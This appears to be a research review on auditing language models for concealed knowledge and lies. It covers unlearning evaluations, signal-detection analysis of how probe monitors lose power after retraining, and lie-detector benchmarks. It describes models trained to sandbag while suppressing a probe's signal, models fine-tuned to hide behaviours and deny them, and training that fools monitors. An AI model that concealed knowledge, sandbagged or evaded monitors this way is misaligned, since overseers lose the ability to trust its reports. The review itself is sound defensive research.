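Both studies tested zephyr-7b-beta on hazardous biology after RMU and NPO, and their results on this model conflict less than they first appear to. In Dingeto's tests, the recognition score fell from 0.91 to 0.46 with RMU and 0.51 with NPO. Both scores are still well above the 0.25 expected from guessing, and Dingeto calls the fall with NPO partial.

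The decoders may also have learned some of the answers during the test. TOFU's forgotten material consists of 400 questions about only 20 authors, so a decoder trained on most of them can learn what answers to expect. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some TOFU questions and found that its accuracy on others improved significantly. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model never trained on the forgotten authors often answered questions about them correctly.

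A decoder could produce correct answers from a model that never had the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare their decoders' output with the unlearned model's output, which doesn't show how much of the recovered material a decoder would have produced from a model that never learned it.

The difference in tasks doesn't easily explain the disagreement. Feng and colleagues used an optimised prompt to recover hazardous biology knowledge from an unlearned model. Accuracy was 53.9% when the model chose a lettered option but 26.3% when it wrote the answer. If the same pattern held here, Dingeto's recognition test should have found more remaining knowledge than the decoders did, but it found less.

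A more likely explanation is that unlearning can move knowledge into a form that a simple readout misses. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested this without training a decoder. They first copied hidden states from a model that had never seen the material into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much less likely the original model became to give the right answer. They then repeated this with hidden states from an unlearned model:

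```
erasure at a layer = drop with unlearned states / drop with never-trained states
```

This ratio is limited to between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the unlearned model's states hurt the answer as much as the never-trained model's states do, which means the knowledge is gone from that layer. It is near 0 if the original model can still answer using the unlearned model's states.

In one example, the answer was "historical fiction" and unlearning had trained the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". At layer 13, the drops were 0.299 and 1.299, a ratio of 0.23. A fixed readout that passed the same layer's hidden states straight to the output layer gave a ratio of 1. Over all relevant layers, the erasure score was 0.801 with the fixed readout and 0.209 with patching. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had distorted the hidden states too much for the fixed readout to work, but the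 original model's later layers could still decode them.

The same could have happened in Dingeto's unlearned models. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) gives some reason to suspect it. After RMU, linear probes found little hazardous knowledge at any layer, but the hidden states were abnormal in size throughout the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues likewise found that RMU did well on multiple-choice questions but leaked more to their decoders than NPO or SimNPO.

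The two studies could also both be right about the models they tested. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 unlearned models and found that 85% had more internal access to the forgotten material than a model that had never seen it. Results varied widely even among models unlearned with the same method. The team also retrained models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. Among the RMU models, 70% of the answers about those other authors came back where patching had indicated shallow erasure, and none came back where it had indicated deep erasure.

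To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to run both readouts on the same unlearned models and questions, and train the same decoders on a comparison model that was never trained on the material. They would also have to keep every question about the test authors out of the decoders' training data. If the decoders recovered no more from the unlearned model than from the comparison model, that would support Dingeto's interpretation. If they recovered more while recognition stayed at the baseline, the recognition readout would be missing knowledge the model still had.

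### What a silent readout can mean

When a readout finds nothing, the model may never have had the knowledge, may have lost it, or may store it in a form the readout can't detect. Dingeto acknowledges that the recognition readout can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge the model never had. Running the readout on a checkpoint from before unlearning can distinguish them, because it should detect the knowledge if the model had it then.

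It is harder to rule out that the answer remains in a form the readout misses. On Gemma-3, recognition was only 0.389 at first, because a few very large numbers in the hidden states dominated the scores. Rescaling the numbers raised it to 0.735. The original score was almost the same as gemma-2-9b's after unlearning, but Gemma-3 still had the answers. On the unlearned gemma-2-9b, Dingeto checked that the readout still worked on a positive control, where it scored 0.751. This makes a general failure of the readout less likely, but it could still have failed on the unlearned material alone.

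A model can also be deliberately trained to hide knowledge from a readout. Dingeto trained a model to underperform on purpose while suppressing its recognition signal. When a trigger was present, the model answered 71% of questions correctly. Without the trigger, the recognition signal was 0.34, close to the baseline of 0.31, and more flexible probes also found nothing. But the model chose the correct option only 11% of the time without the trigger, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so it must still have been working out which answer to avoid.

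Reducing a readout's score during unlearning may hide knowledge without removing it. When Song and colleagues penalised a model for the signal their audit measured, the signal fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained models to resist their decoders, and on the news articles less knowledge returned than with other methods. On TOFU, however, brief retraining brought their model to the same score as one unlearned with NPO.

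Some supposedly erased knowledge can be recovered without retraining. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested models on rephrased questions that had not appeared in unlearning. Among models unlearned with NPO and two similar methods, 77% to 87% still retained the material. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered some forgotten answers by steering hidden states without changing the weights. Dingeto's test for erasure is therefore only as reliable as the search for a prompt or trigger that brings the answer back.

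Some methods teach a model to deny knowledge while leaving nearly all of it in place. Lee and colleagues examined a model trained to answer "I don't know" and found an average erasure of only 0.076. Erasure was 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and other kinds of answer.

Patching can show that an unlearned model still contains information the original model can use, but not that the unlearned model can use it when it replies. If only retraining brings an answer back, "I don't know" may be an honest reply even though unlearning has failed. A developer checking honesty needs to know what the model can use now, while one removing hazardous knowledge must also consider what someone could restore later. Song and colleagues' audit helps with the second problem only for a model as a whole, because it predicted how much knowledge would return but did no better than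 chance on individual facts.

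## How much does a check lose when separability shrinks?

Suppose a readout can distinguish answers a language model is concealing from answers it doesn't have, and further training lowers the readout's AUC from 0.98 to 0.92. Under the simplest model of the scores, this seemingly small drop would mean that a monitor allowing 1% false alarms catches 37% of concealed answers instead of 75%.

### From d′ to a detection rate

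The statistical model comes from signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas, which we apply to a set of replies that all read "I don't know". Some replies are honest because the language model lacks the answer, while others conceal an answer it has. We assume that the probe's scores for honest replies follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that its scores for concealing replies follow the same curve, moved up by d′.

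If someone picks one case of each kind at random, the difference between their scores averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive. As for the threshold, only 1% of honest scores exceed 2.326, so that is where a monitor with 1% false positives has to put it. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution below z:

```
AUC                                = Φ(d′ / √2)
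detection rate, 1% false positives = Φ(d′ − 2.326)
best balanced accuracy             = Φ(d′ / 2)
```

When d′ is 2, for example, the AUC is Φ(1.414), or 0.92, and the detection rate is Φ(−0.326), or 37%.

| d′ | AUC | Best balanced accuracy | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 91% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 64% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 26% | 9% |

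AUC falls slowly at first because it compares each concealing case with all the honest cases, most of which have ordinary scores. Under a strict threshold, a concealing case has to outscore 99% of the honest cases. The detection rate falls fastest when d′ is near 2.3, because that is where the peak of the distribution of concealing scores crosses the threshold.

Many lie-detection studies emphasise AUC. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for instance, uses it as the main measure and leaves strict false-positive limits to future work. When Cooney and colleagues moved from prompted to trained lying, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. If the thresholds were well placed, the formulas convert this to a fall in d′ from about 2 to below 0.8.

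### What a quiet monitor is worth

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 denials are false, so the chance of concealment is 10% before anyone looks at the probe. With 1% false positives, the monitor produces these results:

| d′ | False denials flagged | Honest denials flagged | Chance that a flagged denial is false | Chance that an unflagged denial is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 9 | 89% | 2.7% |
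| 2 | 37 | 9 | 81% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 51% | 9.2% |

At a d′ of 1, an unflagged denial is almost as likely to be false as one that nobody checked, so the lack of a flag is very little evidence of honesty. But a flag still raises the chance of concealment from 10% to 51%. A developer who judges the monitor by how often its flags are right could therefore miss most of the decline.

The total number of flags also falls, from 84 to 18. A developer who assumed that d′ was still 3 would estimate from the 18 flags that only about 11 of the 1,000 denials were false, when the true number remains 100.

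Loosening the threshold recovers only part of the loss. At a d′ of 1, even if the monitor flagged half of all honest denials, an unflagged denial would still have a 3.4% chance of being false. At a d′ of 3, that chance is 2.7%, with one-fiftieth as many false alarms.

For the kind of claim that Cooney and colleagues' strong hope requires, the chance of concealment has to fall to 5% or lower. If it starts at 10%, one unflagged reading can lower it that far only if d′ is at least 2.4 (an AUC of about 0.955). A higher starting chance would require a higher d′.

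### Four changes that look like a weaker monitor

Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items toward the end of a shift. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that they can usually still see the faults but have become more reluctant to report them, and that remedies for reluctance would fail if their ability to see faults had declined. Similarly, when a probe catches fewer concealed answers after retraining, there are at least four possible causes, and they need different fixes. In each example below, d′ starts at 3 and the threshold at 2.326.

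Separability can shrink because the two groups move closer together. If the average concealing score falls from 3 to 1.5, the detection rate falls from 75% to 20%. The false alarm rate stays the same because the honest scores haven't changed, so the loss is easy to miss. It is more noticeable if the scores within each group spread out instead. Doubling both standard deviations also lowers d′ to 1.5, but it raises false alarms from 1% to 12% at the old threshold. If the groups overlap more along every direction, refitting the probe can't restore the lost separation.

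The direction that separates the groups can also rotate. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the averages are (0, 0) for honest cases and (3, 0) for concealing ones. A probe that reads only the first number sees a gap of 3. If training moves the concealing average to (1.5, 2.6), the distance between the averages is still 3, but the frozen probe sees a gap of only 1.5. In general, after a rotation by an angle θ:

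```
d′ of the frozen probe = d′ × cos θ
```

A rotation of 60 degrees halves d′, and one of 30 degrees reduces it by 13%. The rotation of about 55 degrees that Sturgeon and colleagues measured would reduce a d′ of 3 to about 1.7. Refitting the probe restores all of the d′ lost to a pure rotation.

The cosine rule assumes that the two groups form equally wide, round clouds. Tsatsos (2026) derived the rule in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* and tested it on probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos fitted the probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to reasoning models made by training those base models on a stronger model's text. The direction had rotated by 31 to 35 degrees, so under the rule the probes should have retained 82% to 86% of the available d′. They retained 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was in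 directions that don't affect the probe's score. On chat models trained from the same base models, the probes did better than the rule predicts in some cases and worse in others. The angle is therefore only a rough guide to how much a frozen probe has lost.

Third, all the scores may shrink or shift while the threshold stays fixed. Suppose every score halves. The concealing average falls to 1.5 and both standard deviations fall to 0.5, so d′ is still 3 and the AUC is still 0.98. But the threshold is now 1.65 standard deviations above the concealing average, so the detection rate falls from 75% to about 5%. Halving the threshold to 1.163 restores the original performance without changing the probe's weights.

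A shift in scores can look like attenuation. If every score falls by 1, the detection rate drops to 37%, exactly as if d′ had fallen to 2. Unlike attenuation, though, the shift leaves the AUC unchanged and lowers the false positive rate from 1% to 0.04%.

A probe's scores can shift when the questions change, even if the model stays the same. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in one dataset. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in another, even though the probes still ranked toxic requests above ordinary instructions with an AUC of at least 0.94.

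Finally, the information can disappear, leaving d′ at zero in every direction. The AUC is then 0.5, and the monitor flags concealing cases no more often than honest ones. No new threshold or probe can fix this. If training erased the answer, the model has nothing to conceal. But if training removed only the trace that the probe reads, as in Dingeto's model that learned to suppress its recognition signal, the developer needs another kind of evidence, such as a search for triggers.

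Here are the four changes side by side:

| Change | AUC of the frozen probe | Detection at the old threshold | After resetting the threshold to 1% false positives | After refitting the probe and resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing scores move halfway toward honest ones | 0.86 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Direction rotates by 60 degrees | 0.86 | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| All scores halve | 0.98 | 5% | 75% | 75% |
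| Information disappears | 0.50 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The frozen probe gives the same results whether the groups move closer or the direction rotates, so a developer has to fit a new probe to tell these changes apart. That requires new labelled examples from the retrained model, and it is difficult to establish what that model believes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that scores from refit and frozen probes measure different things. A high refit score shows that the information is still readable, but the check already in use may be failing.

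Training can both rotate a signal and make it less separable. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list that paired names with words, and trained probes to read which word belonged to a given name. As one model underwent reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of probes refit during training fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this doesn't divide the loss into rotation and missing information. The information that the refit probes missed could still be present in a form that a linear probe can't use.

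The information could also be at another token. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how well probes could read information about a text's authorship before and after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Little changed at the tokens of the text. But at the final token, where the model forms its answer, probes trained and tested on the same version of the model did worse after post-training in four of six model families. A developer who refit a probe only at the final token could conclude that the information had faded when it was still readable earlier in the prompt.

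### Pooling several questions

If refitting doesn't restore the signal, a developer may still be able to compensate by asking more questions. Suppose the aim is to find out whether a model is hiding its knowledge of a whole subject, and the developer averages the probe's scores over n questions. The gap between honest and concealing models stays the same, but the random errors partly cancel, so each group's scores spread less. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then:

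```
variance of the average score = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n
pooled d′ = d′ × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )
```

Nine questions with independent errors triple d′. A monitor with a d′ of 1 would go from catching 9% of concealing models to catching 75%. The gain is much smaller if the errors are correlated:

| Correlation between errors | 4 questions | 9 questions | 25 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
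| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.41 |

The entries are the factors by which pooling multiplies d′. The factor cannot exceed 1/√ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a modest correlation can prevent pooling from raising d′ from 1 back to 3. With a correlation of 0.2, nine questions raise the detection rate from 9% to only 32%, and no number of questions can raise it above 46%.

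A probe's errors on different questions are probably somewhat correlated, because a probe tends to repeat the same mistake. If it partly tracks how famous a subject is, it will give too high a score to every question about famous people. If retraining shifts all the scores together, averaging them can't remove the shift.

The share of concealing models a check catches depends on how the developer combines the readings. Flagging the model if its score on any question exceeds the threshold creates more opportunities for a false alarm. Gao calculates that ten independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. If the developer tightens the threshold to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, nine independent questions with a d′ of 1 catch only 17% of concealing models. Averaging the same nine scores catches 75% at that rate, because the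 average also counts increases too small to cross the threshold individually.

Pooling also requires the model to behave the same way on every question. If it conceals the answer to only one of nine pooled questions, averaging reduces the gap to a ninth but the spread only to a third, so the pooled d′ is a third of what that question would have given alone. Pooling can therefore help determine whether a model is hiding its knowledge of biology, but it can make a single false "I don't know" harder to detect.

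### Where the normal model misleads

One way to test the model is to see whether it predicts falls in detection from falls in AUC. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reports both for frozen probes applied to updated models. For each monitor, the table converts the median AUC and its median change into a predicted loss at 1% false positives:

| What the monitor detects | Original AUC | Change in AUC | Predicted loss of detection | Measured loss of detection |
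|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 13 points | 12 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 10 points | 7 points |
| Unsafe requests among similar-looking safe ones | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7 points | 3 points |

The predictions are close for two monitors and too pessimistic for the others. This is a rough test, because medians of separate quantities may not be exactly consistent with each other. But it supports the main point that a fall of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUC can lower detection by about ten points.

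Predictions for an individual monitor can be much further off, because the two groups may not have equal spreads. With the AUC still at 0.92 and the standard deviation of honest scores still at 1, a threshold with 1% false positives catches 66% of concealing scores if they are twice as spread out as honest ones, but only 7% if they are half as spread out. The equal-spread model predicts 37% in both cases. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how to check the equal-spread assumption by converting the true and false positive rates at several thresholds to z-scores and plotting the true-positive z-scores against the false-positive ones. The slope equals the honest standard deviation divided by the concealing one, so it should be 1 if the spreads are equal.

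Training can also weaken the signal on only some questions. Suppose it removes the signal from a quarter of concealing cases and leaves d′ at 3 in the rest. The overall AUC falls to 0.86, from which the normal model would predict a detection rate of about 22%, but the true rate is 57%. For the affected quarter, however, the monitor is useless, and an unflagged denial is no evidence of honesty. Such uneven performance is realistic, because probes already differ in how well they detect errors about famous and obscure subjects.

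A monitor can catch more cases even when its AUC is lower. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained a monitor that predicts refusals to concentrate on the scores near strict thresholds. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, detection rose from 78% to 81% and actual false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A version aimed at 5% false alarms failed, and its detection fell from 72% to 57%.

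The formulas also assume that the developer knows exactly where the top 1% of honest scores begins, but the developer has to estimate this from a sample. Even with the threshold set at the highest honest score in the sample, by Gao's formula the developer needs at least 59 independent honest cases to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no more than 5%, and at least 299 to be equally confident that it is no more than 1%.

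Even a large enough sample helps only if later cases resemble it. Gao set thresholds for monitors of AI agents using 100 honest cases, which is enough to set a 10% limit on false alarms. On new tasks, however, two of the monitors raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of cases.

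## Does a check that catches prompted lies catch models trained to lie?

The easiest way to collect lies for testing a check is to instruct a model to lie. But the lies that matter most for safety are those a model has learned in training to tell unprompted. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues published a test of four detectors on both kinds. Three did much worse on trained lies, and the fourth had a built-in advantage.

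### Four detectors and a set of prompted lies

The researchers built a test set called Varied Deception from trivia questions. Each model answered every question twice, once with a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that encouraged honesty and once with one that encouraged lying. The lying prompts used pressure, role-play or a direct order, and half also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. A question counted only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, which suggests that it knew the answer. With 64 prompts of each kind, this gave about 5,000 responses. Some may not be lies, because a model playing a role can adopt the character's beliefs, so Cooney and colleagues use the set mainly to compare detectors:

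- The chain-of-thought judge is a separate language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
- The Apollo probe comes from work that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. It learns from factual statements placed after instructions to be honest or deceptive, and scores a response by averaging over its tokens.
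- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state at the token where the model answers a follow-up question, "Did you lie in the last message?"
- The unrelated-questions classifier, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use hidden states. It asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation, and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes".

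To train the Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers asked models which country a famous city is in, then asked whether they had lied. They instructed each model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. If the city is Kyoto, an honest model answers "Japan" and then "No", while a model told to lie and deny it answers "Peru" and then "No". Both give the same second answer, so the probe can't distinguish them by that answer alone.

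For the last three detectors, the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. A mistake in setting the Apollo probe's threshold had inflated its original detection rate, which fell from at least 96% to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected the mistake. The original threshold must have been too low, so it would also have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

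On prompted lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and compared each detector's balanced accuracy with the models' scores on a public index of general ability. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy, for example, was 0.64 on the small Qwen3-4B and 0.91 on GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models.

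There were exceptions. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B but only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, which ranked highest on the index. The judge scored 0.99 on one model but 0.52 to 0.60 on four older ones that don't write out their reasoning before answering. Part of the judge's improvement may therefore come from having newer models' reasoning to read.

### Thirteen models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues took two versions of Qwen, each with 27 billion parameters, and trained a separate model from each version for each of seven hidden behaviours. They dropped one of the 14 resulting models because it didn't lie consistently. Two of the behaviours are secretly believing that the user is a woman and secretly believing that the user is a man. The other five are deliberately doing mathematics badly in English, steering users away from anything that could harm animals, overpraising the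 work of Anthropic researchers, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly promoting the model itself. Each model refers to its behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it when asked.

To train each model, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its replies. The original model answered about 2,000 questions with this prompt in place, along with some ordinary trivia. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the responses for consistency, and the researchers discarded any whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses, so that it learned to act as though the instructions were still there.

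A model trained on such reasoning might learn to write it by rote. To test this, the researchers gave the gender and mathematics models new tasks where the hidden belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. One was a hedge-fund interview puzzle that disguised a mathematics problem in words. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new questions. The gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because many of the questions have good answers that don't depend on it. For the other four behaviours, the main evidence of belief is the written reasoning.

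The final test used questions about each model's hidden behaviour and about similar behaviours it didn't have. A gender model, for instance, had to say whether it knew the user's gender and whether it knew their hair colour. It denied both, but only the first denial was a lie.

### How far detection fell

These are the median results for the three detectors that don't read the written reasoning:

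| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes have the same AUC on trained lies but very different balanced accuracies. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of at most 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe comes close to that limit, but the Apollo probe falls far short. The Apollo probe's threshold must therefore be badly placed for these models, and moving it could recover much of the lost balanced accuracy.

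But a new threshold can't restore the lost separation. By the same formulas, d′ fell from 1.9 to 0.95 for the Apollo probe, from 1.6 to 0.95 for the Did-You-Lie probe, and from 2.1 to 0.4 for the unrelated questions. At a d′ of 0.95, a monitor set to allow 1% false alarms would catch fewer than one lie in ten.

The judge scored 0.82 on trained lies, helped by the researchers' use of the same written reasoning to verify the models' beliefs. That was still lower than the 0.95 and 0.97 it scored on prompted lies from the original Qwen models.

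### Was fine-tuning the cause?

Cooney and colleagues refitted every trainable detector on each of the 13 models, so frozen probes can't explain the fall. But they used prompted lies for the refitting, so the probes learned how each retrained model represents a lie it is told to tell, which may differ from how it represents the lies it was trained to tell.

The hidden behaviours also differ from the prompted lies in subject. Lying about one's own behaviour may not resemble giving a wrong trivia answer, even without any fine-tuning. To separate the two causes, the researchers gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B the gender instructions as a system prompt and asked it the same questions:

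| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.51 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.85 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.86–0.90 | 0.96 |

The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also failed on prompted lies, so fine-tuning isn't needed to explain their failure on the trained gender models. The Did-You-Lie probe worked well on the prompted version but less well on the trained version, a decline that Cooney and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning.

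That conclusion is reasonable, but fine-tuning both altered the model's weights and let the researchers remove the instruction to lie from the prompt. Every lie in the probe's training data came from a model prompted to lie, so the probe may partly detect a model acting on an instruction to deceive. The instruction's presence alone can't explain the score of 0.85, because it was also in the prompt when the model truthfully denied knowing the user's hair colour. But the model had to act on the instruction only when the question was about gender. If the probe relied on that difference, fine-tuning removed a cue and may not have weakened the model's representation of its belief.

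*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It compared two directions that separate deceptive from honest responses, one for when a model is told to deceive and one for when it deceives spontaneously, without instructions. The two were about 59 degrees apart for made-up information and 64 degrees for omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous deception worked almost perfectly on instructed deception, but those trained on instructed deception did less well on spontaneous deception.

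The angle alone can't explain this asymmetry, since it is the same whichever way the probe transfers. The probes trained on instructed deception may have also learned to use traces of the instruction, which are missing when the deception is spontaneous. Most developers fit their checks on prompted lies, so they would be transferring them in the less successful direction.

### Liars' Bench and a public contest

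In 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues had already released Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained lies from several open-weight models. Both the Apollo type of probe and the method of asking unrelated questions had balanced accuracies near chance in many of its settings.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* helps explain why. In it, Moustafa, Feser and Mai applied probes trained on other kinds of lies to four of the benchmark's tests, using Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. For each test, they then trained a new probe on half of the data and tried it on the other half.

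| Test | AUC of six transferred probes | AUC of a probe trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows instructions to mislead the user about itself, for example by claiming to be human | 0.44–0.84 | 1.00 |
| The model, trained to keep the user's gender secret, denies knowing it | 0.29–0.61 | 1.00 |
| The model gives wrong answers to dangerous multiple-choice questions | 0.31–0.64 | 0.75–0.82 |
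| The model denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.12–0.42 | 0.94–0.95 |

Only the gender secret involves a model deliberately trained to lie. There, the transferred probes did little better than guessing, and some did worse, but the probe trained on the same test separated lies from honest replies perfectly. The hidden states therefore still contained information that distinguished the two groups. That information may not have been about belief, because replies within one test often share wording and subject matter, which the new probe could have learned.

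The last row is the closest to an honesty check on knowledge, and the transferred probes did worst there. At an AUC of 0.12, a probe ranks most pairs backwards. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 0.88 but ruin its performance on the first test. A developer without labelled examples from the new setting wouldn't know whether to reverse them.

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection contest held in July, tested detectors on a wider range of models induced to lie. EleutherAI, a research group that competed in it, reports that the contest's baseline version of the Did-You-Lie probe had an average balanced accuracy of 0.502 and an average AUC of 0.565 across three models and two datasets. The AUC ranged from 0.34 to 0.85. EleutherAI later tested five linear probes on a larger collection of lies, and each gave significantly reversed results on at least one dataset.

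EleutherAI's best method relied mainly on a small language model that checked the claims in each reply against its own knowledge. The method's average AUC was 0.926 without hidden states and 0.945 when the team added signals from inside the model.

Such a judge can do better than chance even when every reply is the same. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know the answer. Three judges separated the false denials from the true ones with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether the judge could answer the question itself gave about 0.82. The judges were probably inferring what Gemma knew from what they knew themselves, so a probe that separates denials about trivia with an AUC of 0.8 may only be detecting easy questions.

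### Were the earlier models lying at all?

Some of the poor results could come from replies wrongly labelled as lies. If a model has learned a false reply as a reflex, or has come to believe it, a detector is right not to flag it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For three families, the developers had checked only that the models showed the intended behaviour, and one of these teams wrote that its models probably don't think of themselves as sandbagging.

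Many of these models are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama, which had not been trained to deceive or to have hidden goals, yes-or-no questions about whether it had been. It falsely confessed on 17% to 27% of the questions, depending on the question set. If a model reports on itself this poorly, a false denial may come from confusion rather than an intent to deceive.

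The same doubt applies to ordinary assistants. Smith and colleagues note that models trained to refuse some requests sometimes deny abilities they clearly show elsewhere, and that nobody knows whether the models are aware of those abilities.

Some of the official answers in Liars' Bench may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the official answers to the dangerous multiple-choice questions that Llama answered. The reviewer disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A wrong official answer doesn't necessarily make the label wrong, because a lie is a response that contradicts the model's own belief. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much these errors affected the benchmark's results.

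The objection weakens good results as well as bad ones, since a detector that succeeds on a reflex hasn't been shown to detect lies. It is a much weaker objection to the results for the 13 newer models. Suppose the Did-You-Lie probe were as accurate on real trained lies as on prompted ones, and treated sincere replies mislabelled as lies like any other honest reply. For mislabelling alone to lower its balanced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.65, about half of the supposed lies would have to be sincere. That proportion seems too high for the mathematics and gender models, which usually acted on their hidden beliefs in new situations, but it is harder to rule out for the other four behaviours.

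Detectors also have trouble with new kinds of lies from models that nobody trained to deceive. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies from ordinary models under pressure in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lies used in training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75. Detectors trained on one false claim of inability often detected another, but those trained on factual lies didn't detect lies told during role-play. The detectors seem to have learned the features of each setting more than what lies have in common across settings.

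These labels were uncertain too. Hopkins and colleagues had another model review them, which changed about a quarter, and suggest that some of the responses still labeled as lies were reflexes or changes of belief. Still, their results show that a detector can lose much of its accuracy on new lies even if the model's weights don't change.

### Probes trained on more kinds of falsehood

The best evidence that trained lies remain readable comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained larger probes on far more varied data. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. In each, the conversation itself or common knowledge shows whether the model's last reply is false. In about three quarters of them, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first reply and the answer to the follow-up can each be honest or dishonest, and all four combinations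 appear, so a probe has to detect whether the latest answer is false and can't rely on signs of an earlier lie.

Their most flexible probe, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, while the Did-You-Lie probe reads one layer at one token. The researchers insert first "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer to the follow-up question, and subtract one of the probe's scores from the other. This cancels anything the two versions have in common, such as the subject of the conversation.

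In one test, two trained models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the conversations had the same structure. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

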